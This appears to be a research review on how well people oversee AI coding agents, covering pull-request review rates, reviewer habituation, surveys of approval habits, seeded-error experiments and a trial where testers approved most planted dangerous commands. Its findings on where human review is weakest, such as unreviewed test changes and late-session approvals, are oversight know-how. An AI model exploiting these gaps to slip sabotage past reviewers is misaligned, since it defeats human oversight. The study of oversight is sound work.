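People have a later chance to review code when a pull request is opened. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub codebases. The data come from AIDev, a public collection covering roughly the first seven months of 2025. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, and only AI reviewers had commented on another 23%. Humans reviewed about 16%, including 1,316 without AI and 4,034 alongside it.

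In the codebases that supplied both agent-written and human-written pull requests, the two kinds received almost the same amount of review. The lack of review therefore does not seem to be neglect of AI-written code in particular.

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | AI reviewers only | Any human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by agents | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, in codebases with both | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
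| By humans, in codebases with both | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |
| By agents, in the other codebases | 23,980 | 74.4% | 15.4% | 10.2% |

In the codebases where a comparison is possible, people took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of humans'. The overall figure for agents is only 16% because most of their pull requests were in other codebases, where 10% had a human reviewer (the last row, calculated by subtraction). The comparison includes no human-written pull requests from those codebases, so their maintainers may review everyone's work just as rarely. The 16% therefore describes agents' pull requests in this collection, but it doesn't show that code gets less review because an AI wrote it. About 69% of the human-written pull requests in the comparison also had no recorded human reviewer.

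A maintainer may read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues count such cases as unreviewed because the records don't show whether anyone read the change. Their count also includes unmerged pull requests, which do no harm if they go unreviewed.

Comment counts can also overstate how much review takes place. People wrote 11,118 comments on the agents' pull requests, but 28% only steered an agent, for example by telling it to fix a formatting error or rerun the tests. In the codebases with both kinds of author, steering made up 25.9% of human comments on agents' work and 1.6% on human work. Some of these instructions must have followed careful reading, because a person has to notice a fault before asking an agent to fix it, but a person can tell an agent to rerun the tests without knowing anything about the code.

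In these codebases, people took part in agent and human pull requests about equally often, but they wrote roughly 40% fewer comments on the agent ones (0.43 per pull request, compared with 0.74), excluding steering and messages to other automated tools. These counts include remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), which Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate from technical criticism.

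### Coverage has risen since 2025

More recent records suggest that people now look at most of the agent-written code that gets merged. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 public codebases up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to roughly 12%, slightly below the figure of about 14% for human-written pull requests. The study counts any human participation as a review, including a comment from the person who opened the pull request.

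Agents' work appears to get much less independent review than humans' work. Averaged across projects over the whole period, the pull request's own author was the only human to examine the work in 40.1% of agent pull requests and 21.5% of human ones. Somebody else took part in about 25% of agent pull requests and 48% of human ones.

But if the agent counts as the author and the person who launched it as an independent reviewer, the share of agent pull requests with independent review rises to about 66%, well above the 48% for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible. The stricter one seems better for catching faults. The person who launched the agent didn't write the code and may notice faults the agent missed, but they chose the task, want it finished and may share the misunderstanding that caused them. Under the looser definition, Joel Reymont would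 count as an independent reviewer of the OCaml change that he "didn't question".

Projects also choose which kinds of change to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human-written work varied less, from 8% to 14%. Prioritising review by risk works better against honest mistakes than against sabotage, and here the least reviewed changes were to tests, which reviewers often rely on to judge the rest of the code.

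The median time to merge an agent's pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026, while the human median rose from about five hours to eight. Twenty minutes is too short for a long audit of a large change, but the longer times don't prove that such audits took place, since a request may spend nearly all of that time in a queue.

Findings differ on how much discussion the agents' work receives. Agarwal and colleagues found no review comments on 50.2% of agent pull requests and 37.9% of human ones. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments on average than human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated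 code.

These results can all be true. If half of the agents' pull requests get no comments and a few get dozens, the average can still be high. Comments from automated tools may also inflate the totals when researchers don't separate them out. More rounds of review might mean that reviewers looked more closely, or that the code had more problems.

### Do reviewers become less strict?

Reviewing more pull requests would help less if each reviewer became easier to satisfy. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people in the AIDev collection, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between people's first tenth of reviews and their last, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review,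 and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

These approval rates are not comparable to the much higher 97% for permission prompts. A GitHub reviewer can leave a comment without approving or rejecting anything, and most of the reviews ended that way, whereas someone facing a permission prompt has to answer before the agent can continue.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where people check less after a run of good experiences. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same codebases fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, so reviewers may have had a growing backlog and less time for each request. But the companies behind the agents also updated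 them during those months, and if the code got better, it would be reasonable to approve more of it and comment less.

This does not necessarily contradict the rise in coverage that Agarwal and colleagues found, because the periods barely overlap and the two studies measure different things. A project can have a person look at every pull request while reviewers object less often.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, again found that approvals rose, but the comments people wrote were no less informative than before. They were as varied in vocabulary, as specific about the code and as likely to ask for something concrete, and their average length stayed at about 18 words. This weakens the case for carelessness, because one might expect vaguer comments from reviewers who had begun to skim.

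The pattern resembles the shift in threshold in laboratory searches for rare targets. Reviewers may understand the code as well as ever but object only when a fault is obvious. The records would look the same if the agents were writing better code. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting the faults in the code these reviewers approved, and neither paper reports that count.

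## Surveys: what people say they check

Researchers can tell little from logs about how carefully people read, so they have also asked people what they check. Surveys can cover private company code and work outside software, but people may misremember what they checked or describe habits they wish they had.

### Reviewing code and approving actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked users of coding agents how carefully they review the code an agent writes and the actions it needs approval to take. They recruited people in August and September 2026, first through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant could receive $6.

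The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They first removed 122 for reasons such as missing answers, duplication or failed attention checks. Five of these came from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. Next they removed 251 that had taken less than 13 minutes, compared with 24 for the typical pilot participant. Finally, they read 38 suspicious responses and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The time limit removed about two thirds of the social media responses left after the first step and none from Prolific. It probably excluded some honest people who answered quickly, but the main results were in the same direction in both groups.

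About half of respondents (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. This gap could easily be chance in a sample of this size, although a moderate real difference is also possible.

The 61% includes people who often approved just one of the seven listed types of action without close review. The shares for single types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. If people's answers about the seven types were unrelated, even 21% for each type would mean that about 81% of people often approved at least one without close review. The actual figure for all respondents was 64%, so people who often did this for one type must have been more likely to do it for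 others. Wu and colleagues point out that this is sometimes reasonable, because a familiar or low-risk action may not need a close look.

Respondents who inspected diffs said they looked more closely at four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Another possibility is that cautious people both inspect diffs and look more closely at these actions.

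Of the respondents who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 20% kept or checked a record of their agents' actions, so most might have no routine for noticing when a command did damage that left no trace in the code.

### Does knowing about incidents make people more careful?

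Nearly three quarters of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as an agent writing a password into code. Yet 70% of them often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of people who reported no incidents or concerns.

Heavier use could explain this, since someone who works with agents all day hears about more incidents and has more prompts to get through. Wu and colleagues tested this with a regression, a statistical method that let them adjust for how often and how long people had used agents, and for whether they were recruited through social media or Prolific. Before the adjustment, the odds of often approving without close review were 3.0 times as high among people who knew of incidents as among those who didn't. After it, they were 2.8 times as high, with a plausible range from 1.3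 to 5.8.

Those adjustments are coarse because the survey did not measure how many prompts people see. Two people who have both used agents daily for a year count as similar even if one sees five prompts a day and the other sees 200. Wu and colleagues themselves propose that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

Cause and effect could also be reversed, because people who approve actions freely may have more incidents of their own to report. Or people who know what can go wrong may have a stricter idea of "close review" and admit to more lapses. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will get people to check more closely.

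The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did. The regression for incident awareness did not test this difference. The safety-critical category covers any system whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. The result is alarming if these respondents write software for hospitals or vehicles, but operational harm might also include late deliveries caused by a warehouse program. Some of these developers may rely on extensive testing later, but that cannot undo a command that has already run.

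People who gave agents more autonomy did not appear to compensate with other precautions. They also approved actions without close review more often in 48 of 77 comparisons, each covering one kind of work and one type of action. None of 110 comparisons showed a link between greater autonomy and the use of a particular safeguard.

### How people decide what to skip

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve were the researchers' colleagues at Microsoft, and most of the 17 gave their agents small tasks, so the interviews are better evidence of developers' habits than of how common those habits are.

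Much of the oversight these developers described happens before the agent writes any code. They list actions it must never take, draft a plan with it and split large tasks into pieces they can test separately. They rarely watch the agent work. They review the result at the end, using shortcuts because they can't read everything.

Some developers check the plan and assume the agent followed it. One who does this said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." Some developers also treat passing tests as proof that the code is right, which is risky if the agent wrote the tests too. Developers also skim the names of new functions or the agent's summary of its changes. Skimming may reveal that a whole component is missing, but it is unlikely to reveal a wrong comparison sign inside one.

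They also tend to trust the agent more where they know less. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said they had reviewed every line "and they looked legit". This person could truthfully tick "carefully reviewed all code" in a survey, though they may not have known enough Go to recognise a subtle fault. Another developer gives the same request to two agents and is more confident when their answers agree. Comparing answers helps catch errors if the agents make different mistakes, but both may have learned the same one.

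People also say they check more carefully when more is at stake. One interviewee reads and approves every line of code that will join a larger system, while another lets the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) likewise said they review code for live systems more strictly than internal or experimental work. This fits poorly with what Wu and colleagues found among people working on safety-critical systems. They also found that differences between kinds of work, such as testing and planning, explained only 2% of the variation in how much autonomy people gave agents, while differences between people explained 28%. The same person may still be stricter when more is at risk, since kinds of work are not the same as stakes. But a company that relies on developers to adjust their care to the risk will get very different amounts of care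 from different developers.

Even someone who wants to read everything may have to read it several times. One interviewee said that after asking an agent to fix one problem, they have to review the code again because the agent may have changed other parts too.

### Trust and checking in Sonar's survey

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) is larger, better known and easier to misread. It surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025. Sonar sells software that checks code, so it benefits if companies worry about unchecked AI output. It also uses the survey to advertise, claiming that users of its product are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code.

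The two most quoted results from Sonar's survey are that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, and that only 48% always check it before committing it. The 96% covers everyone who did not choose "completely agree" for the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct", including people who somewhat agreed. Complete trust would be unwise for human-written code too, and Sonar does not report how many developers fully trust that.

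In Sonar's survey, 48% of developers completely agreed that they always check AI code before committing it. Another 27% somewhat agreed, which might mean that they check nearly all of it. The headline of Sonar's January 2026 press release shortened the result to "Only 48% Verify It", and ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reported that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code. Someone who skips the check on one commit in twenty should not agree that they always check, but it would be wrong to count them among people who never do.

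In the survey, 38% of respondents said reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, and 27% said it takes less. Reviewers may also check AI-generated code differently. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers reported using about the same range of checks for complicated logic whether a person or an AI had written it, but relying less on trust in the author and on the author's explanation when the author was an AI. Some asked for smaller changes, or refused a pull request until a human could explain it.

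People who check most of the time still let faults through. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and found that 99.1% had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. One bug in a thousand changes is enough for a developer to be counted, so this is not a failure rate, and most programmers could say the same of their own code. The more informative finding is that people who said they read the code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs.

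### Scientists and system administrators

Scientists who write code seem to judge it mainly by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 researchers' accounts, collected in July and August 2025, of a single task they had done with AI. Most worked at US universities, and ChatGPT was their most common tool.

| How researchers judged the AI's work | Share of accounts |
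|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |

The surveyed researchers answered in their own words, and O'Brien and colleagues counted only the checks they mentioned. Someone who read the code but wrote only "I ran it" was not counted as having read it, so the real share doing each check is probably higher.

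Running code is an outcome check, and it works well for a chart when the scientist knows what the chart should look like. It is much weaker for a simulation, where a wrong number may look as plausible as the correct one. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between people's confidence in their judgement of the code and the checks they reported. Confidence depended more on how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task.

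For system settings, the best available figures come from another vendor, Spacelift, which sells software for managing them. Panterra Group surveyed 406 IT decision makers at North American organisations on its behalf. According to *Survey Surfaces Rise in IT Incidents Attributable to AI Coding Tools*, 33% said they would apply AI-written configurations to live systems without any review, and another 43% would do only a minimal review. Spacelift's *2026 Infrastructure Automation Report* (2026) combines these groups as 76% willing to proceed with "little to no scrutiny", though a minimal review may be enough for a one-line change.

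These answers describe what people would do, and a manager may not know how carefully an administrator reads each change. Even so, a third is a high share for settings that can expose a whole company's data. Only 20% said they track the error rate of AI-generated changes, so most of these organisations have no figures of their own on whether skipping review is safe.

### Stated and recorded behaviour

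In some surveys, people report more caution than the logs seem to show. In a survey for Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of respondents used agents. MSP Channel's *AI agents in the workplace* reports from the same survey that 63% rarely or never let agents finish tasks without human oversight. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many people could belong to both groups, because someone who never sees a prompt may still inspect the finished work and count that as oversight.

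Survey figures for checking are sometimes lower than observed ones. In Sonar's survey, 48% of respondents said they always check AI code, but in the public GitHub codebases that Agarwal and colleagues followed, a human took part in reviewing more than 80% of merged agent pull requests by early 2026. Sonar asked whether developers check the code themselves every time, whereas the GitHub figure includes any pull request on which at least one person left a comment.

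Part of the difference comes from who is in the sample. Surveys count each person once, while an approval rate counts each prompt, so heavy users affect the approval rate much more. Suppose nine people see ten prompts a day and read them all, and a tenth person sees 1,000 and reads none. In a survey, 90% would truthfully say that they read every prompt, but the group as a whole would have read only 8% of its prompts. Volunteers may also be unusually interested in agents or worried about them.

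Another possible reason is that some people answer in ways that make them seem responsible. Wu and colleagues kept their survey anonymous to reduce this, but respondents may still understate how often they approve without looking, in which case the true share is above 64%. Others may be mistaken about their own work. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer. None of these surveys compares people's answers with logs of their own sessions. Latif and colleagues come closest, because they watched 14 developers build an application with their usual tools before interviewing them.

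Survey figures and approval logs would disagree even if every respondent were honest, because reviewing code and approving actions are different tasks. A developer can quickly approve 50 prompts in an afternoon, then spend an hour reviewing the diff and accurately report being a careful reviewer. But the diff would not show that one of the approved commands had copied a customer database to an outside server.

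## Experiments with ordinary mistakes: what reviewers notice

Researchers can measure how many mistakes people miss by seeding faults, which means planting errors that look like honest mistakes, and counting how many of them reviewers find. Logs and surveys can't show this number. Experiments can also test how well people understand code that an AI has just written for them. Recent experiments on code have mostly measured understanding, reading time and opinions, and have rarely counted missed faults.

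### Understanding code that an agent wrote

*Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises an experiment with 47 people that Perry and colleagues published in 2022. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more confident that it was secure. The experiment is poor evidence about code from current models, but the participants' misplaced confidence is a reason to test what people know about code they have accepted.

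*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 computer science students at two US colleges. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a browser game similar to noughts and crosses, in which each player places two symbols per turn. The researchers randomly gave half of them an agent that edited their files directly. The other half got a chatbot that offered only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it.

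Agent users met more of the game's requirements and finished sooner, but they did much worse on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Their scores varied with how they handled the agent's changes:

| How agent users handled changes | Users | Average score on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the changes automatically | 6 | 61.5% |
| Edited or rejected the changes | 15 | 66.1% |
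| Accepted all files with one click | 20 | 66.4% |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 77.7% |

The rows overlap because some students used more than one method. Even those who reviewed the code file by file scored lower than the average chatbot user. Only seven students did this, and they had also done better on a web programming quiz before the experiment, so the reviewing itself may not explain their higher scores.

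The questions are also an imperfect measure of someone's ability to check code. Half tested memory, such as which functions the program contained, and a reviewer can look that up. The questions closest to a reviewer's work asked how the website would change if somebody altered a given extract, and these were the only type on which agent users were not clearly worse. Balepur and colleagues therefore show that agent users know less about their code, but not that they would miss more faults with the code in front of them.

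A working game did not show that the student who made it understood the code. Students with better web skills built better games when they used a chatbot. Among agent users, skill made no detectable difference to the game, but it still predicted how well they could answer questions about the code. Several agent users saw no need to review the changes because they could preview the website. One rarely reviewed anything, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

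In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues found a smaller loss of understanding in a more varied group of 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each participant did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. With AI, the typical participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but the median share of correct answers to questions about their own code fell from 100% to 87.5%. Part of that drop may be because people who finish more of a program have more to remember and explain.

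Poor understanding matters most when the code changes again. Balepur and colleagues asked the students to extend their games, for example with a reset button, this time with only the chatbot to help. Suppose the new button clears the board but not the count of symbols the current player has placed. If someone presses it halfway through a turn, the next game's first turn allows only one symbol. The diff would look complete because the count is in code that hasn't changed. A student who wrote the turn-taking rules knows the count exists and may think to check it, but one who accepted the rules unread has to discover the count before they can notice that the button doesn't reset it.

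The results of the extension task fit this explanation. Agent users started with better games but extended them only slightly more successfully. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, agent users did worse than chatbot users. However, the task required students to write code, and reviewing somebody else's extension might be easier. The experiment also lasted only about two hours. On a real project, each change someone accepts without understanding adds to the code they would need to understand to check the next one.

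### Reading time and thoroughness

People may spend longer reading something they believe an AI wrote without reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Humans wrote all the code, but comments in some files attributed certain passages to a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. Some participants saw a passage with this label and others saw the same passage without it, so differences in code quality cannot explain the results.

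Participants looked longer at labelled passages, mainly when the code was complex. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage, but the label made almost no difference for passages of a few simple lines.

Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by how far the eyes jump between pauses. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming or skipping parts. The label did not change this distance. The researchers conclude that people spent more time on supposedly AI-written code but did not review it more thoroughly, even though many said they had.

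Jump length is an indirect measure, though. Someone who reads a passage twice at their normal pace makes jumps of the same length but takes longer and may notice more. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at buggy code tended to find more bugs, so the extra time may have been useful.

It may also have had little to do with distrust of AI. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it in their review. Some looked back and forth to see whether the code did what the prompt asked. Unlabelled passages had no prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the word "AI" from the effect of having a prompt.

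Participants who trusted AI more expected its logic to be right and its style to be clumsy, so they concentrated on readability and consistency. Those who trusted it less looked for logical errors. One test manager said they paid little attention to AI-labelled code unless they had time to spare, but the eye tracker showed that they spent longer on it than on other code.

Reviewers can spend longer on a change without reaching a different decision. In Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), *An Eye for Trust*, 37 students reviewed six fixes to a Java program, each labelled high or low priority. The label affected how long they took, and they put more visual effort into the high-priority fixes, but it did not affect whether they accepted a fix. The experiment used students and did not present the code as AI-written, but it is another reason not to substitute review time for a detection rate.

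### What reviewers accept as evidence

Reviewers say that they demand more from AI-written changes. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 239 practitioners from 31 countries answered matching questions about pull requests by humans and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI ones less, and 11% said they trusted them more. Their standards for approval differed too:

| What practitioners said they do | Human author | AI author |
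|---|---|---|
| Approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and make a note of the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Pause the review if nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Fewer respondents treated tests as sufficient for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, yet more said they would run or inspect them (65%, compared with 52%). These answers are compatible because a test can help a reviewer investigate a change even if passing it isn't enough to justify approval. Reasoning through the critical cases is a better safeguard, but only if the reviewer understands the code well enough to identify them.

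A survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* had similar results. Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed automated tests. For refactoring, 146 were less willing when an AI had written the change and 21 were more willing. The gap was smallest for added tests, where 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. These figures probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and referred specifically to explanations from a human. *Plausible Is Not Enough* has a similar weakness. Respondents saw the human version of each question and then the AI version on the same page, and some may have exaggerated the contrast.

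Experiments that change only the label have found much less caution. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short pieces of code. The message describing each change stated that the author had or had not used AI. This statement made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left.

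The Microsoft result does not necessarily contradict the surveys. Nearly 98% of the engineers themselves used AI to write code, so the label may have seemed unremarkable. The label also described a human author who had used AI as a tool, whereas the surveys asked about changes that came mainly from an AI and that perhaps nobody could explain. Some engineers may have overlooked the label, but others clearly read it. Engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written responses about AI-labelled code, compared with 7 of 236 about the rest.

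The engineers did rate identical code as better, more readable and more secure when its supposed author was a principal engineer rather than one at the most junior level. An AI-written change may therefore seem safer if a senior colleague submits it, even if that colleague hasn't read it.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, measured decisions instead of ratings. They showed 385 participants a code change with a suggested revision, which was sometimes wrong, and asked whether to accept the revision. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The study found no statistically supported difference between revisions labelled as human and those labelled as AI.

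The effect of complexity is more worrying, because review should be most useful for complex code. Participants in the eye-tracking experiment spent the most extra time on complex AI-labelled code, but Singh and colleagues' results suggest that people may still let through more errors in such code.

Explanatory comments have no effect on how a program runs, but they can also affect what people accept. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) describes an experiment with 173 programmers that compared AI-generated solutions with and without such comments. The comments affected how closely the programmers' final code resembled the AI's, regardless of the programmers' expertise. Similarity measures how much of the AI's code they adopted, but not whether they adopted its mistakes.

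### Clinicians and wrong AI advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

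Dratsch and colleagues compared the same radiologists' answers under right and wrong advice rather than randomly assigning them to separate groups. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, deliberately biased AI advice also made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the effect.

Errors planted by researchers may differ from the ones an AI makes by itself. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without a real AI system. The AI was wrong in 120 of the assisted diagnoses. The pathologists got 26 of these right (22%) and gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93. But they had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of those 93, so only 12 were right without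 it and wrong with it.

The AI's own errors in this trial were concentrated in cases that people also found difficult. Errors seeded by researchers can fall on easy cases, where a person working alone would have been right and bad advice can do more damage. A seeded experiment can therefore overstate how much the AI misleads people. Even so, the pathologists in this trial missed nearly four in five of the errors that occurred naturally.

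Supporting evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had been right on their own resisted incorrect AI advice 65% of the time. They resisted it 92% of the time when they judged that none of the cited sources supported it, but only 35% of the time when they thought at least one did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so the cases where they found support may also have been harder. The result still suggests caution about the explanations and passing tests that come with an agent's pull request.

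The medical percentages should not be applied directly to code, because a radiologist chooses among a few categories with the whole image in view, while a code reviewer may have to find one bad line among thousands. The reviewer can also run the code, and a radiologist reading a mammogram has no equivalent check. Code reviewers probably also find it hard to judge independently after seeing a plausible answer, and experience probably reduces this problem without removing it.

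### Detection rates for ordinary mistakes

In Kemerer and Paulk's older study, careful review caught just over half of the defects in human-written code. The clearest figures for people checking an AI's mistakes come from medicine and range from about 20% to 46%. There is much less evidence for AI-written code, although several research teams have come close to measuring a rate.

Butler and colleagues had 447 engineers review three pieces of code containing eight seeded bugs in total, which gave 3,576 opportunities to see whether a professional found a known bug. But the researchers were studying bias, so they analysed ratings and the number of comments, and did not report how many bugs the comments identified. Some engineers left no comments on faulty code. Partway through, the researchers began to require at least one comment, which could have made people look harder. Matching the comments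 to the bugs would still give a useful detection rate, though only for short pieces of code that the reviewers had been asked to examine.

Khojah and colleagues also put faults into all four of their files, but they told participants that they would not assess their performance, and they did not score it. Singh and colleagues recorded whether people accepted incorrect revisions. This measures detection, but in a fairly easy form of review, because someone who has to accept or reject one suggestion already knows where to look. In a pull request that changes dozens of files, the reviewer must first find where the fault is.

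None of these experiments measures how many ordinary mistakes people catch in a full-sized pull request from a current coding agent. There appears to be no published experiment that plants ordinary mistakes in AI-written configurations or laboratory protocols and counts how many people catch before following the instructions.

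## Experiments with planted dangers: how often people stop them

Researchers have measured how often people catch dangers more directly than how often they catch ordinary mistakes. The largest experiment, Anthropic's 2026 trial, tested whether people decline a dangerous command when a coding agent asks to run it.

### One dangerous prompt per session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or declined an AI agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because the researchers had changed only the text on the screen.

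Anthropic reports that the testers declined 143 of the 1,053 commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval is about 11.6% to 15.8%, so chance can't explain the low rate, though flaws in the design might. When Anthropic ran the same commands through the automated check that has since replaced most of the prompts, the check blocked 937 (89%).

Approval by these testers would provide almost no protection, lowering a 1% risk only to 0.87% even if they never declined a safe command. Anthropic does not give a false-alarm rate from the trial for either the testers or the automated check. This omission matters more for the check, because a check that blocked 89% of all commands, safe or dangerous, would have had the same detection rate.

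The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Research on vigilance would lead us to expect this decline. However, Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided when each tester would see the command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. The overall rate of 13.6% also depends on the timing, since it would have been about 5% if the command had always appeared after 50 other prompts.

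### Combining the tester and the automated check

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers declined six that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester declined | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

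Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers alone missed 910 commands. Adding the check would have reduced that to 110, but the check alone would have missed only 116.

The testers added even less protection than expected from their low detection rate. They declined 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% (six of 116) of those it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The difference is probably too large to be chance. Some commands may have been harder than others to recognize as dangerous, both for people and for the check.

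Six extra catches among 1,053 dangerous commands is about one in 176. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, someone would have to answer about 176,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the check missed. At five seconds a prompt, that would take about 244 hours.

This calculation applies to a person who sees every prompt and has got used to approving them. Someone who saw only a few doubtful commands a week might do much better. Anthropic also tested the people and the check separately, and the testers might have paid even less attention if they had known the check was there too. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the check would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

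### How the design may have affected the result

The testers probably caught fewer of the planted dangers because they were not working on their own projects. They had no files or customers to lose, and they may not have known the project well enough to tell which commands belonged in it. A developer with access to an employer's live database has more reason to read the prompt.

Keeping the purpose secret made the trial more realistic, because a warning would have led people to look for danger. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them. This could have made them more careful, or made them hurry if they thought the study measured how fast they finished the coding.

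Other features of the experiment probably made the dangerous command easier to catch than it would be at work. It was clearly dangerous, and because the researchers had swapped it in, it may have had little to do with what the agent was doing. A harmful command in real work might look like the natural next step. Developers may also go months without seeing one, whereas every tester saw one in a single session.

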